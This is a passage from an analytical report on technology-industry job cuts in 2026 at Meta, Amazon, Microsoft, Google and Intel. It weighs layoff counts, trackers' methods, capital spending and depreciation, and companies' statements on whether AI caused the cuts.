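| Assumed yearly cost of each job | Yearly saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.7–1.8% |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 2.8–3.0% |
| $700,000 | $5.6 billion | 3.9–4.1% |

On the middle assumption, a full year's saving would cover about 3% of one year's capital spending. Meta spent $34.91 billion in the third quarter, or about $380 million a day, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The saving would cover ten or eleven days at that rate. Meta has to spend another $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its forecast, and at that pace the saving would cover about a week.

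The saving within 2026 is smaller still, because the layoffs came in May and Meta had to pay severance. If pay stopped on 20 May, Meta would save about $2.5 billion by the end of December, or $1.3 billion after severance. If the average person stayed on the payroll until the end of July, the net saving would be about $0.5 billion. Both net savings are under 1% of the year's capital spending. The cash saved is lower again, because Meta gives its staff a large part of their pay in shares.

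Even much larger cuts would not have paid for Meta's capital spending. Filling the 6,000 vacancies would have cost $3 billion a year, so counting that as a saving brings the total to $7 billion, or 5% of capital spending. A 25% cut of the kind discussed under Project OT would have saved about $10 billion, or 7%. Dismissing all 78,865 employees would have saved $39 billion, or 28%.

Meta paid for its capital spending from sources other than the layoffs. Its operations brought in $64.1 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, more than the $50.9 billion it put into capital spending, whereas Oracle had to borrow to cover a large shortfall. Meta also sold $24.9 billion of bonds in the second quarter. It stopped buying back its own shares, on which it had spent $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025. Stopping the buybacks freed more than five times as much cash in six months as the layoffs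 would save in a year.

Since then the margin has narrowed. Free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter and minus $2.1 billion in the third. A saving of up to $1 billion a quarter matters against a shortfall of that size, though it is tiny compared with the spending that caused the shortfall.

### Depreciation and the pressure on profit

Payroll savings look larger when compared with profit, because accountants treat salaries and data centres differently. When Meta pays an engineer $500,000 for a year's work, nearly all of it normally reduces that year's profit. When it buys $500,000 of chips that last five years, it spends the cash at once, but depreciation reduces profit by only $100,000 a year.

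The $4 billion saved on 8,000 jobs covers about 3% of the $140 billion cash cost of everything Meta buys in 2026, but it would offset a larger share of the yearly depreciation charged against profit. If the purchases last seven years on average, with chips wearing out sooner and buildings later, they will add $20 billion a year to depreciation once all of them are in use, and the savings would offset 20% of that. If they last five years on average, the charge would be $28 billion and the savings would offset 14% of it.

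Meta's depreciation and amortization (a similar charge for assets such as patents) had already risen to $6.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.34 billion a year earlier. The layoffs would save about $1 billion a quarter, or about half of that increase.

Meta's depreciation will rise. Its capital spending in the second quarter was almost five times its depreciation, and the value of its property and equipment rose by $49 billion in six months. Some of that equipment was presumably not yet in service and so had not begun to reduce profit.

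A company has little control over depreciation once it has bought the equipment. It can buy less in future or raise its estimate of how long its machines will last, but it cannot get back the money it has spent. Payroll is easier to reduce at short notice. In October 2025, Meta's finance chief told investors that infrastructure would be the largest source of expense growth in 2026, followed by employee pay. In July 2026, Meta still expected operating income for the year to exceed 2025's. To meet that target while depreciation rose, Meta had to increase revenue quickly or cut other costs, and it was doing both.

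(Operating income did fall 37% in the third quarter, but mainly because of a $9.89 billion charge for settling lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Meta reached that settlement in August, so it cannot explain layoffs announced in April.)

### Whether Meta cut jobs "to pay for AI"

The savings from the layoffs would cover only a small part of Meta's spending on data centres, so the company could have kept all 8,000 people and still built almost everything it planned. Between April and October it raised the low end of its capital-spending forecast by $10 billion, two and a half times what the layoffs would save in a year.

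Gale's phrase about offsetting investments is more accurate as a statement about profit, because a saving equal to half the growth in depreciation is a meaningful offset. The saving would help Meta's managers show investors that they were controlling costs while spending heavily on equipment that had not yet paid for itself.

AI also raised Meta's spending on people. Share-based pay was $7.66 billion in the second quarter, up $2.8 billion on a year earlier, even though headcount had fallen by 1%. That increase is nearly three times the quarterly saving from the layoffs. Meta does not say who received the shares, but it had been hiring expensive AI researchers, who probably account for part of the increase. At $500,000 per employee, the 7,000 transfers moved about $3.5 billion a year of existing payroll into AI work, nearly as much as the layoffs removed.

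Meta's research and development spending, which pays most of its engineers, fell after the layoffs from $21.7 billion in the second quarter to $20.1 billion in the third, according to figures collected in Who Reports Today's *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results*. Severance costs that did not recur probably account for part of the drop. Third-quarter spending was still 32% higher than a year earlier and $2.4 billion higher than in the first quarter of 2026, before the 8,000 were laid off.

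## Amazon: about 30,000 office jobs and a changing explanation

Amazon, the online retailer and cloud-computing company, cut about 30,000 office jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. Four months before the first round, chief executive Andy Jassy had predicted that AI would shrink the company's office workforce. Two days after that round, he told investors that the reason was culture and that neither money nor AI was really behind the cuts. Meta's managers, by contrast, presented their layoffs as a way to offset the company's investments.

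### Two announcements, one programme

In a post to staff on 28 October 2025, Amazon said it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 more cuts in a post on 28 January 2026. Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of human resources, signed both posts. Smaller rounds followed.

| Announced or confirmed | Jobs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 | Devices, advertising, Prime Video, human resources, operations, Alexa, cloud computing |
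| 28 January 2026 | About 16,000 | Cloud computing, retail, human resources, media |
| July 2026 | Not disclosed | The unit that builds Amazon's own large AI models |
| 7 October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly Stores, which runs the shopping website |
| 29 October 2026 | Hundreds | – |
| 1 December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Kindle, books, Amazon Business, human resources |

The figures for the last three rounds come from Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026), Miller's *Amazon reportedly cutting hundreds more jobs* (2026), and Betz's *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (2026).

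The first two rounds were part of one programme. In October 2025, Amazon had confirmed only 14,000 cuts, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a full target of 30,000. The January round brought the total to that number. Galetti said in January that many teams had settled their changes in October, while others "did not complete that work until now".

A count for 2026 alone therefore includes only a little over half of the programme, because the October round falls in 2025. Layoffs.fyi listed 17,267 layoffs at Amazon for 2026 by early September, comprising the January round and about 1,300 from smaller cuts. The split affects the comparison between the two years, because Lee's count for 2026 was only 699 people ahead of 2025 on 2 September. If he had entered all 30,000 under 2025, when the programme began, 2026 would have been about 31,000 behind.

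Counting layoffs by leaving date instead of announcement date would also change the yearly totals. Amazon's official notice to Washington state about the October 2025 round covered 2,303 employees, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters*. Their leaving dates ran from 26 January to 26 May 2026, so a tracker that uses announcement dates counts all of them in 2025.

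The two figures also measure slightly different things. Galetti described the 14,000 as an "overall reduction" after cuts in some areas and hiring in others, so Amazon may have removed more than 14,000 existing jobs. She described the 16,000 only as the roles affected. Most affected employees in the first round, and most of those in the United States in the January round, had 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, and anyone who found one stayed.

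Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees in October 2025, out of about 1.56 million in total, according to ABC7 News' *Amazon cuts 14,000 corporate jobs as spending on artificial intelligence accelerates*. The 30,000 jobs were 8.6% of the corporate workforce, not far below the 10% of staff that Meta laid off in May, but less than 2% of Amazon's total workforce. Changes in the total would hide cuts of this size. Chain Store Age reports that Amazon took on 250,000 seasonal workers for the 2025 holidays, which is more than eight times the number of office jobs cut in the two rounds.

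### What Jassy and Galetti said about AI

Jassy's memo of June 2025 is mostly about Amazon's AI products, with a prediction about jobs near the end. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some of today's jobs and more in other kinds, and that it was hard to know "where this nets out over time". But he added that over the next few years "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce", because using AI across the company would make it more efficient. He did not say how many jobs would go or in which departments. Some later coverage was firmer than the memo, such as a Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) report that Amazon had said it planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers.

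Galetti's main reason in October was bureaucracy, and she called the cuts a continuation of work Jassy had begun in 2024 to remove layers of management. She cited AI to explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She called it "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and wrote that it let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly". Her argument was about keeping up with competitors. She didn't claim that AI had taken over the work of anyone in the 14,000, though a reader who remembered Jassy's memo could easily have drawn that conclusion.

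Two days later, Jassy answered a question about the layoffs on an investor call about Amazon's quarterly results. He said the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. He gave culture as the reason, explaining that a company that grows as fast as Amazon had ends up with many more people and layers.

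In the January 2026 post, Galetti repeated the October wording about layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI. The closest she came was a reference to "a world that's changing faster than ever". Amazon's explanations later in the year were vaguer. After both the early October and the December cuts, spokespeople said the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities".

These statements conflict less than the headlines suggested, because a forecast for the next few years and a denial about "right now" can both be true. Jassy had also made the argument about culture a year before the October call, so it was not an excuse invented for that call. The company did change how much weight it gave to AI, from a great deal in June 2025 to some in October and none by January. A tracker that sorts layoffs by the employer's stated reason could reasonably list the first 14,000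 cuts under AI and the next 16,000 under restructuring, although both were part of the same programme.

### Removing layers and automating tasks

A management layer is one level of supervisors between the chief executive and the people who do the detailed work. Suppose a vice president is responsible for 216 engineers and every manager supervises six people. The engineers need 36 managers, who need six senior managers, who report to the vice president. That makes 42 managers in two layers. If each manager supervised about 15 engineers instead, 15 managers could report directly to the vice president. This would remove one layer and 27 management jobs without changing the engineers' work.

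Jassy argued for this in his 2024 memo, writing that rapid growth had added managers and layers. The result, he wrote, was "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings", longer chains of approval and staff who hesitated to make recommendations because somebody above them would decide. He asked each large division to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. If the number of individual contributors stays the same, a 15% rise means 13% fewer managers. A company could also raise the ratio without layoffs by turning managers back into individual contributors.

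When a company automates a task, software does the work and the company needs fewer of the people who used to do it. Removing a layer of management instead eliminates reviews and meetings that the company thinks it can do without, or leaves them to the remaining managers. This requires no new technology, and companies were doing it long before generative AI.

The two explanations also imply different layoffs. Cutting management layers should mainly affect managers across the company, while automation should affect individual contributors in the jobs where AI tools work best. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest company to target managers, whom Meta and Google had also been cutting.

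A large share of the 30,000 people who lost their jobs were probably not managers. If one in seven of Amazon's corporate employees managed other people, the company had about 50,000 managers, and meeting the 2024 target would have removed about 6,500 of them. Taking all 30,000 cuts from that group would have left only 20,000. Even if one in four employees were a manager, it would have removed a third of them. The Washington notice also suggests that many were not managers, since it listed more than 600 software development engineering roles, over a quarter of the total, and most people in such roles write software and do not supervise anyone.

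Amazon may have cut the engineers' jobs without automating them, since companies that reorganize often merge teams and drop projects, which removes individual contributors too. Still, removing layers of management explains only part of the cuts unless Amazon had unusually many managers. Amazon could show how large that part is by publishing the ratio that Jassy told his divisions to raise, as it stood before and after the cuts.

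AI may also make it easier to remove layers of management. A manager with software that summarizes progress reports might be able to supervise 15 people instead of six. In June 2025, Jassy wrote about making Amazon faster and leaner and added that "AI will be a substantial catalyst here".

### The teams and their AI tools

Amazon did not publish a breakdown by team for either large round. Employees told Reuters about the divisions listed in the table for October 2025, as Zawya reports, and Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) adds logistics, payments and video games. Retail Insight Network names the units affected in January. Amazon also spread the severance costs widely, mainly across technology and infrastructure, sales and marketing, and general administration, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. It recorded them in the quarter that ended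 on 30 September 2025, so the plan must have been well advanced four weeks before staff heard about it.

The best evidence for automation comes from the smaller cuts of early October 2026. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they affected customer service, support for the independent sellers who use Amazon's site, and retail engineering. Jassy's memo had described AI tools for all three kinds of work: a customer service chatbot rebuilt with generative AI, services that nearly half a million sellers were using to create product pages, and tools Amazon was selling to help developers write code.

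The match is suggestive but inconclusive. The chatbot replaced an earlier chatbot, so some of its work may already have been automated. The seller tools save sellers time, but they reduce Amazon's own work only if fewer sellers then ask for help. Jassy did not say in the memo how many hours any of these tools saved.

The cuts in human resources are harder to connect to AI. The department lost jobs in both large rounds and again in December, and Fortune (2025) reported two weeks before the first round that Amazon was preparing to cut as much as 15% of it. Jassy named no AI tool for human resources work in his memo, although he planned to build agents for administrative departments. A simpler explanation is that a company shrinking its office staff needs fewer recruiters.

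Of Amazon's cuts, those in July are the hardest to attribute to automation, because they affected people who build AI. A spokesperson told Millward that Amazon was "sharpening our focus" on the projects that mattered most to customers (*Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, 2026).

### Doubts about Amazon's account

Gizmodo asked why a company doing so well would dismiss 14,000 people, and noted how quickly Jassy had played down any connection to AI. Amazon's quarterly sales had just risen 13% from a year earlier, to $180.2 billion, and its cloud revenue had grown 20%. Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData also noted the company's good growth but was less suspicious. In a statement quoted by ABC7 News, he said Amazon was operating "from a position of strength" and called the cuts a deep cleaning of its corporate workforce, an explanation close to Jassy's own.

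Amazon's strong results rule out an emergency, but the company may still have had a financial motive for the layoffs. Meta was also growing quickly when it laid people off to protect its profits from the cost of its data centres, and Amazon was building data centres too.

Many reports gave a third reason, that Amazon was still undoing its pandemic hiring. *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) takes this view, which overlaps with Jassy's remarks about fast growth. But Amazon had already made one large correction. Jassy announced just over 18,000 job cuts in January 2023, including those made the previous November, and about 9,000 more two months later. If pandemic hiring also explains the 30,000, those 27,000 cuts were less than half of what was needed. Employees' accounts also fit this explanation poorly. CRN found that many of those who posted on LinkedIn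 about losing their jobs in October 2025 were not recent hires, and one had survived many earlier rounds of layoffs.

The 2022–23 cuts are also a reason to be careful about blaming AI. They were nearly as large as the later programme and fell on many of the same divisions, including retail, human resources, advertising and cloud computing, when generative AI could do little office work. This precedent makes Jassy's denial more believable, though AI tools were far better by 2026.

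Amazon's incentives do not show whether AI contributed to the layoffs. The company sells AI services to other businesses, so it would benefit from claiming that AI had made its own offices more efficient. But it also has reason to deny this to employees who fear for their jobs. Most suspicion of employers in 2026 concerned AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway, whereas Amazon's critics suspected it of hiding AI's part.

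In January Galetti had also reassured staff who feared broad cuts every few months. "That's not our plan," she wrote, but she added that every team would keep making adjustments. Strictly speaking, Amazon has kept to this, since none of the later rounds with a known size came near 16,000. But hundreds of people lost their jobs on each of three occasions between early October and early December. After the December round, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reported that the company had again denied AI was the cause. Spokesperson Brad Glasser's statement to KIRO 7, in *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), mentions only team structures and the need to "move fast".

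## Microsoft and Google: cuts without one announced total

Microsoft and Google cut staff in 2026, but neither announced a total for the year. Microsoft announced 4,800 layoffs in July. It also paid about 3,000 long-serving employees to retire, and in October it offered about 60,000 others severance if they resigned. Google has not announced any numbers. Microsoft says AI did not replace the people it laid off, and Google did not mention AI in its statement about its main known cuts.

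### How a company can shrink quietly

A large employer can reduce its headcount without announcing a mass layoff. It can split the layoffs into small rounds, each limited to one team or country. It can also run a voluntary exit programme, which offers money to employees who choose to resign or retire. The company decides who is eligible but not who accepts, so it risks losing people it wanted to keep.

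Stricter performance reviews have a similar effect. A dismissal for poor performance is not strictly a layoff, because the job still exists, but the company can leave it empty. It can do the same when people resign. If 8% of a 200,000-person workforce resigned in a year and the company replaced none of them, headcount would fall by 16,000, twice the size of Meta's May layoffs.

Removing management jobs, as Amazon did, lowers headcount only if the managers leave instead of moving to other work.

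The trackers see only part of this. The table shows what their stated methods would probably let them count.

| Method | Layoffs.fyi | TrueUp | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rounds of layoffs | If the press reports them or Lee can verify them | If somebody reports them | If the employer announces them |
| Voluntary exits | Apparently not | Unclear | Only as part of an announced cut |
| Dismissals after performance reviews | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
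| Unfilled vacancies | No | Probably not | Only as part of an announced cut |
| Managers moved to other work | No | No | No |

Layoffs.fyi appears to leave out voluntary exits. In early September the site listed about 4,800 people at Microsoft, which is the size of the July layoffs alone, so Lee seems not to have counted the roughly 3,000 who took retirement.

Voluntary programmes can also inflate layoff counts. Rhodes (2026), in *Microsoft Lists 60,000 Microsoft Layoffs as Tech Cuts Top 200,000*, apparently mistook the number of people eligible for the October offer for the number laid off. Adding 60,000 people to TrueUp's October total would have raised it by 31%.

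### Retirements, layoffs and an exit offer at Microsoft

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Voluntary retirement, United States only | About 8,750 eligible, about 3,000 accepted |
| 6 July | Layoffs, mainly in sales and consulting | About 3,200 |
| 6 July | Layoffs at Xbox, the video-game division | About 1,600 |
| After 6 July | Further layoffs planned at Xbox | About 1,600 |
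| 26 October | Voluntary exit offer in four countries | About 60,000 eligible, fewer than 3,000 expected to accept |

The retirement programme was the first in Microsoft's 51-year history, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* (2026). It was open to employees at or below senior director level whose age and years of service added up to at least 70, except those on sales incentive plans. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) put the number of eligible employees at 8,750, out of 125,000 in the United States.

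Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, said that more than 30% of those eligible accepted. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) puts the number at around 3,000. Microsoft later reported that the programme had cost less than expected, which suggests that it had planned for more people to accept or for each departure to cost more.

Microsoft did announce a total for its July layoffs. Coleman's 6 July memo to staff, *The latest in our company transformation*, put it at about 4,800 roles, or 2.1% of the workforce. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, separated the company-wide cuts from those at Xbox, which will lose 3,200 people, or 20% of its staff, including further planned layoffs. These cuts run through Microsoft's 2027 fiscal year, which ends in June 2027, so some may not belong in a count for 2026. Microsoft is also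 moving four game studios to new management, which could take their employees off its payroll without a layoff.

Official records cover only a small part of the July round. Microsoft's WARN notice (the advance notice of a mass layoff that US law requires) covered 605 jobs in Redmond, where it has its headquarters, or an eighth of the total, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *Microsoft to lay off 605 employees at Redmond, WA location*. WARN notices leave out employees abroad, such as those Microsoft dismissed in Romania. Fox 13 links all 605 jobs to Xbox, whereas GeekWire describes about 600 cuts in Washington state as part of the whole round.

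The October offer reached far more people. It was open to eligible staff in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India, up to the rank of vice president. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, reports that US staff who accept get at least eight weeks' pay, continued vesting of their shares, health care and help with finding work. They leave on 31 December. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*, reports that UK staff had until 9 December to decide, so the final number of departures was not yet known in early December.

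Forecasts of how many people will leave vary widely. Millward forecasts 18,000 departures, based on the spring programme's 30% acceptance rate. Microsoft expects less than 5%, or fewer than 3,000 people, to leave, according to Devadasan's *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees* (2026). The lower forecast is more believable because the spring programme was for people near retirement and had more generous terms, as OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026) notes of the terms.

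Microsoft will pay severance to some people who would have resigned anyway, so the programme will reduce headcount by less than the number of acceptances. If 8% of the 60,000 resigned in an ordinary year, that would be 400 a month without any offer.

The retirements, the July layoffs, the rest of the Xbox cuts and 3,000 acceptances add up to about 12,400 departures, of which 6,400 are layoffs. Microsoft cut more in 2025, when it eliminated more than 15,000 positions, or about 7% of its workforce, according to Fortune (2025). Those cuts came mainly in two rounds, about 6,000 in May and 9,000 in July. One aim was to have fewer layers of managers, Newsio (2025) reported.

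### Why Microsoft's headcount fell by only 5,000

Microsoft had about 223,000 employees on 30 June 2026, the last day of its financial year. That was 5,000 (2.2%) fewer than a year earlier. The financial year included the 9,000 layoffs of July 2025 but not the 4,800 of July 2026.

If headcount fell by 5,000 in a year with 9,000 layoffs, Microsoft must have hired about 4,000 more people than it lost through resignation and retirement. This estimate ignores any businesses it bought or sold. The true figure may be larger, because some people who got notice in May 2025 were probably still on the payroll at the end of that June. Headcount was 228,000 in both June 2024 and June 2025, despite the May 2025 layoffs.

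Microsoft's workforce therefore shrank slightly, while its makeup changed more. Coleman wrote in July that the company had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year. GeekWire reports that Microsoft expected continued hiring to keep its Washington state workforce at around 52,000 despite the July cuts.

A larger fall in Microsoft's headcount may follow. Chief financial officer Amy Hood said in the spring that headcount was lower than a year earlier and would probably keep falling (Сизов, 2026, *Звільнення в технологічних компаніях у 2026 році*). If Microsoft otherwise only replaced people who left, the July layoffs, the remaining Xbox cuts and 3,000 voluntary exits would reduce headcount to just under 214,000 by June 2027. Microsoft has been hiring more people than it needs to replace those who leave, so the actual number could well be higher.

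### Microsoft's denials about AI

Coleman's July memo addresses AI's part in the layoffs more directly than most employers' statements do. She wrote that the eliminated roles "are not being replaced by AI", but also that AI could now automate some of employees' daily tasks. Both statements can be true if AI saves a little time in many jobs without taking over any one of them. But with those savings the company may also need fewer people, and Microsoft has published nothing that shows whether this happened.

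Microsoft had a business reason for the cuts at Xbox, which accounted for a third of the July layoffs. Xbox's chief executive, Asha Sharma, wrote, "Our business today is not healthy," in a memo quoted in the Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, including many at Xbox* (2026). She put the division's profit margins at between a third and a tenth of those at comparable businesses.

AI played a clearer part in the sales and consulting cuts, though not as a substitute for staff. Coleman connected them to Frontier Company, a new Microsoft division whose engineers work alongside customers to help them adopt its technology, including AI. Microsoft was changing what it sells and how, and seems to have decided that it therefore needed fewer traditional salespeople and consultants. Whether these layoffs are AI-attributed depends on the definition. They could be counted if any employer statement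 naming AI is enough, but not if AI must have taken over the work.

Coleman did not mention AI in her October post about the exit offer, and a Microsoft spokesperson said AI was not driving the buyouts, according to a KUOW report that OPB republished. The list of eligible teams gives the spokesperson's claim some support. It includes the people who build Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, but excludes marketing staff, according to Devadasan. An offer aimed at work that AI does well would more likely have included marketing. But the heads of each organization decided whether it would take part, so the list may reflect separate staffing needs more than a company-wide plan.

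The denials also do not rule out a financial motive. Microsoft's spending on property and equipment rose from $64.6 billion to $115.9 billion in the year to June 2026. Millward reports that KeyBanc, an investment bank, saw the exit offer as an attempt to protect profit margins as AI infrastructure costs rise. As at Meta, the savings are small compared with the spending. Assuming each job costs $300,000 a year, the 4,800 layoffs would save about $1.4 billion a year, or a little over 1% of that year's spending. The savings could still help margins, because Microsoft, like Meta, spreads the cost of a data centre over many years.

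Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, explained the cuts to Fortune by saying that Microsoft grew quickly during the pandemic and that its workforce was still relatively large after several rounds of cuts. This explanation does not depend on automation or data centres. It fits Microsoft's total headcount, which did not fall between June 2024 and June 2025.

### Google's cloud cuts and missing total

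In early June, Business Insider reported that Google had laid off staff in its cloud division. The cuts affected the Threat Intelligence Group, which investigates hackers and attacks by governments, and Mandiant, a security company Google bought in 2022. Other cloud employees lost their jobs, but the number is unknown, according to Business Today (2026).

A Google spokesperson said the company regularly reviews its structures so that it is well placed to meet "the evolving demands of our customers and the industry", in a statement published in Analytics Insight's *Cloud Layoffs Hit Google as Tech Giants Redirect Billions Toward AI* (2026). In it, the spokesperson did not deny the layoffs but gave neither their size nor a specific reason for them.

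The cloud division's quarterly revenue had risen 63% from a year earlier and passed $20 billion for the first time, Сизов reports. Its backlog of signed contracts had nearly doubled, to more than $460 billion. Weak overall demand for cloud services therefore cannot explain the layoffs. But a cloud business can grow by renting out more computing power, as Oracle's did, without needing more security researchers.

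PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in at least one case Google made cuts to move money elsewhere, not to reduce its spending. That is consistent with shifting its budget towards AI, but it is not evidence that AI had taken over the researchers' work, and Google has not said that it did.

Google has reduced staff in other ways too. Herrera reports that it offered buyouts to selected employees in June, and Сизов adds that it used continuous performance reviews and reorganizations. Trackers are least able to count cuts made by these methods.

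Google also reduced the number of managers in charge of small teams by 35% over a year. It had given its staff the same percentage in August 2025, so most or all of the reduction probably came before 2026. The figure would also include managers who stayed at Google but took on a larger team or went back to writing software, so it is not a count of layoffs.

Without a company total, outsiders have made their own estimates. Сизов cites a range of 1,500 to more than 3,000 engineers for 2026. Executive Digest's *Tecnológicas cortam quase 140 mil empregos em 2026* (2026) reports industry sources' estimates of hundreds or even thousands of jobs, in the United States and elsewhere. Google has confirmed none of these numbers. Because the first estimate covers only engineers, the overlap between the two is little reason to trust either. The uncertainty matters less for judging the industry than for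 judging Google, because 3,000 people would be only 1.5% of TrueUp's October total.

Headcount would be a better guide. Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes it every quarter, and it rose from 183,323 at the end of 2024 to 190,167 at the end of September 2025, even though Google was offering buyouts and removing managers in that period. These figures predate the 2026 cuts, so they cannot show whether the workforce shrank afterwards. But hiring can easily hide a reduction. Alphabet was adding a net 760 or so people a month, and at that pace it would replace another 3,000 in about four months.

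## Intel, Dell and Cisco: three hardware makers with different reasons

Intel makes processors, Dell makes computers and servers, and Cisco makes the equipment that connects them. All three sell to companies building AI data centres and featured in press coverage of technology job cuts in 2026. Their reasons for cutting jobs differed. Intel had heavy losses and too few orders to fill its factories. Dell's workforce has shrunk by about 10% a year for three years, most recently in a year of record sales. Cisco was highly profitable and said it was moving money towards AI products.

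The headline numbers also measure different things.

| | Intel | Dell | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the reduction | 23,800 in 2025, then 4,000 from January to September 2026 | About 11,000 | Fewer than 4,000 |
| Share of the workforce | 22%, then 5% | 10% | Under 5% |
| What the number measures | Fall in headcount | Fall in headcount | Announced layoffs |
| When it happened | Mostly 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 | From 14 May 2026 |
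| Company's results | Losses in 2024 and 2025, recovery in 2026 | Record yearly revenue | Record quarterly revenue |

### Intel's losses and unfilled factories

Intel had 132,000 employees in 2022, according to Fierce Sensors' *Intel lays off some data center group workers amid unit revenue growth* (2026). In August 2024, it planned to cut 15% of its staff, which Ortutay's *Intel slashes 15,000 jobs and suspends dividend* (2024) described as an attempt to turn the business around and compete with its more successful rivals, Nvidia and AMD. Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025 and began another restructuring. In a memo that July, Tan (2025) told employees that Intel was making "hard but necessary decisions to streamline the organization".

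Intel's trouble started with its factories. It makes most of its own chips, whereas Nvidia and AMD pay other companies to make theirs. Between 2021 and 2024, Intel spent heavily to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads in chip manufacturing, and put up factory buildings ahead of expected demand. It also hoped to make chips for other firms, but acknowledged in its annual report for 2025 that it had few outside customers.

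Intel concluded in 2024, and again in 2025, that it had more manufacturing equipment than it needed. A partly empty factory still costs its owner most of what a full one does. Intel took charges of $3.3 billion and then $950 million on the surplus, dropped planned plants in Germany and Poland, and slowed construction of another in Ohio.

Intel's other problem was weak demand, because data-centre operators were spending on systems built around graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, often instead of the central processors that Intel sells. Fortune wrote that Intel had missed the chip industry's most profitable new market in decades. Its revenue slipped from $54.2 billion in 2023 to $52.9 billion in 2025 while spending on AI chips soared, so its share of what customers spent on processors must have fallen. AI therefore contributed to Intel's layoffs by shifting customers'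 spending to its rivals.

Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024. Part of that came from writing down tax benefits it no longer expected to use, but its operating loss alone was $11.7 billion. The 2025 loss was $267 million, but would have been much larger without a $5.6 billion gain from selling 51% of Altera, a subsidiary that makes programmable chips. A rating agency downgraded Intel's credit in August 2025, and in December the company completed a $5 billion sale of new shares to Nvidia.

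The job cuts made a significant difference to Intel's finances. Intel spent $3.7 billion less on research, marketing and administration in 2025 than in 2024, mainly because it was paying fewer people. That reduction equals about a third of its net capital spending for the year. At Meta, a full year's saving from the May layoffs would cover about 3% of capital spending.

### Which Intel cuts belong to 2026

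Most of Intel's workforce reduction came before 2026. The December figures below are from Millward's *Intel Confirms Data Center Group Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Results* (2026), the March and June figures are from Intel's second-quarter results (2026), and the September figure is from Globes' *Intel implementing more layoffs* (2026).

| Date | Employees | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 108,900 | – |
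| June 2025 | 101,400 | −7,500 |
| December 2025 | 85,100 | −16,300 |
| March 2026 | 83,200 | −1,900 |
| June 2026 | 82,300 | −900 |
| September 2026 | 81,100 | −1,200 |

Intel's headcount fell by 23,800 in 2025, partly through the sale of Altera and resignations. About 3,000 Altera workers stopped being Intel employees when the sale closed in September. Intel also reports that 7.9% of its regular staff resigned that year, or about 7,000 people. That leaves roughly 14,000 layoffs, retirements and paid voluntary exits. The actual number is higher by however many people Intel hired, because new hires offset departures in the headcount. Intel's severance costs for the year were $1.8 billion, or just under $130,000 for each of the 14,000, which is a plausible amount.

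Intel's headcount fell by 4,000 in the first nine months of 2026. If employees kept resigning at the 2025 rate, about 4,700 would have left in that time, so resignations could account for the whole decline. The headcount figures alone do not show that Intel laid anybody off in 2026.

Intel confirmed layoffs in its data-centre group in July. It began another round in its IT division on 16 November, according to TechSpot's *Intel's layoff spree continues as hundreds of IT workers face the axe* (2026). Intel has not said how many workers either round affects, and the November cuts came too late to affect the September headcount.

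Some of Intel's 2026 reduction also carries out decisions made in 2025. By the end of December 2025, the company had recorded $2.0 billion of the $2.2 billion it expected that year's restructuring plan to cost, and it planned to finish the rest in 2026. It still owed $417 million in severance. In 2025 it also began closing its assembly and testing operation in Costa Rica and moving the work to Vietnam and Malaysia, and the closure is due to finish by the end of 2026.

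Tan's original target, announced in summer 2025, was for Intel to end that year with a core workforce of about 75,000. In June 2026, Intel still had 77,600 employees, excluding those at its self-driving subsidiary Mobileye and other separately run businesses. If "core" covers the same employees, Intel was still working towards a goal it had meant to reach six months earlier.

A list that shows 15,000 or 20,000 Intel job cuts in 2026 therefore has the wrong year. A defensible total for 2026 would include only the two confirmed rounds, whose sizes are unknown, and any cuts remaining from the 2025 plan.

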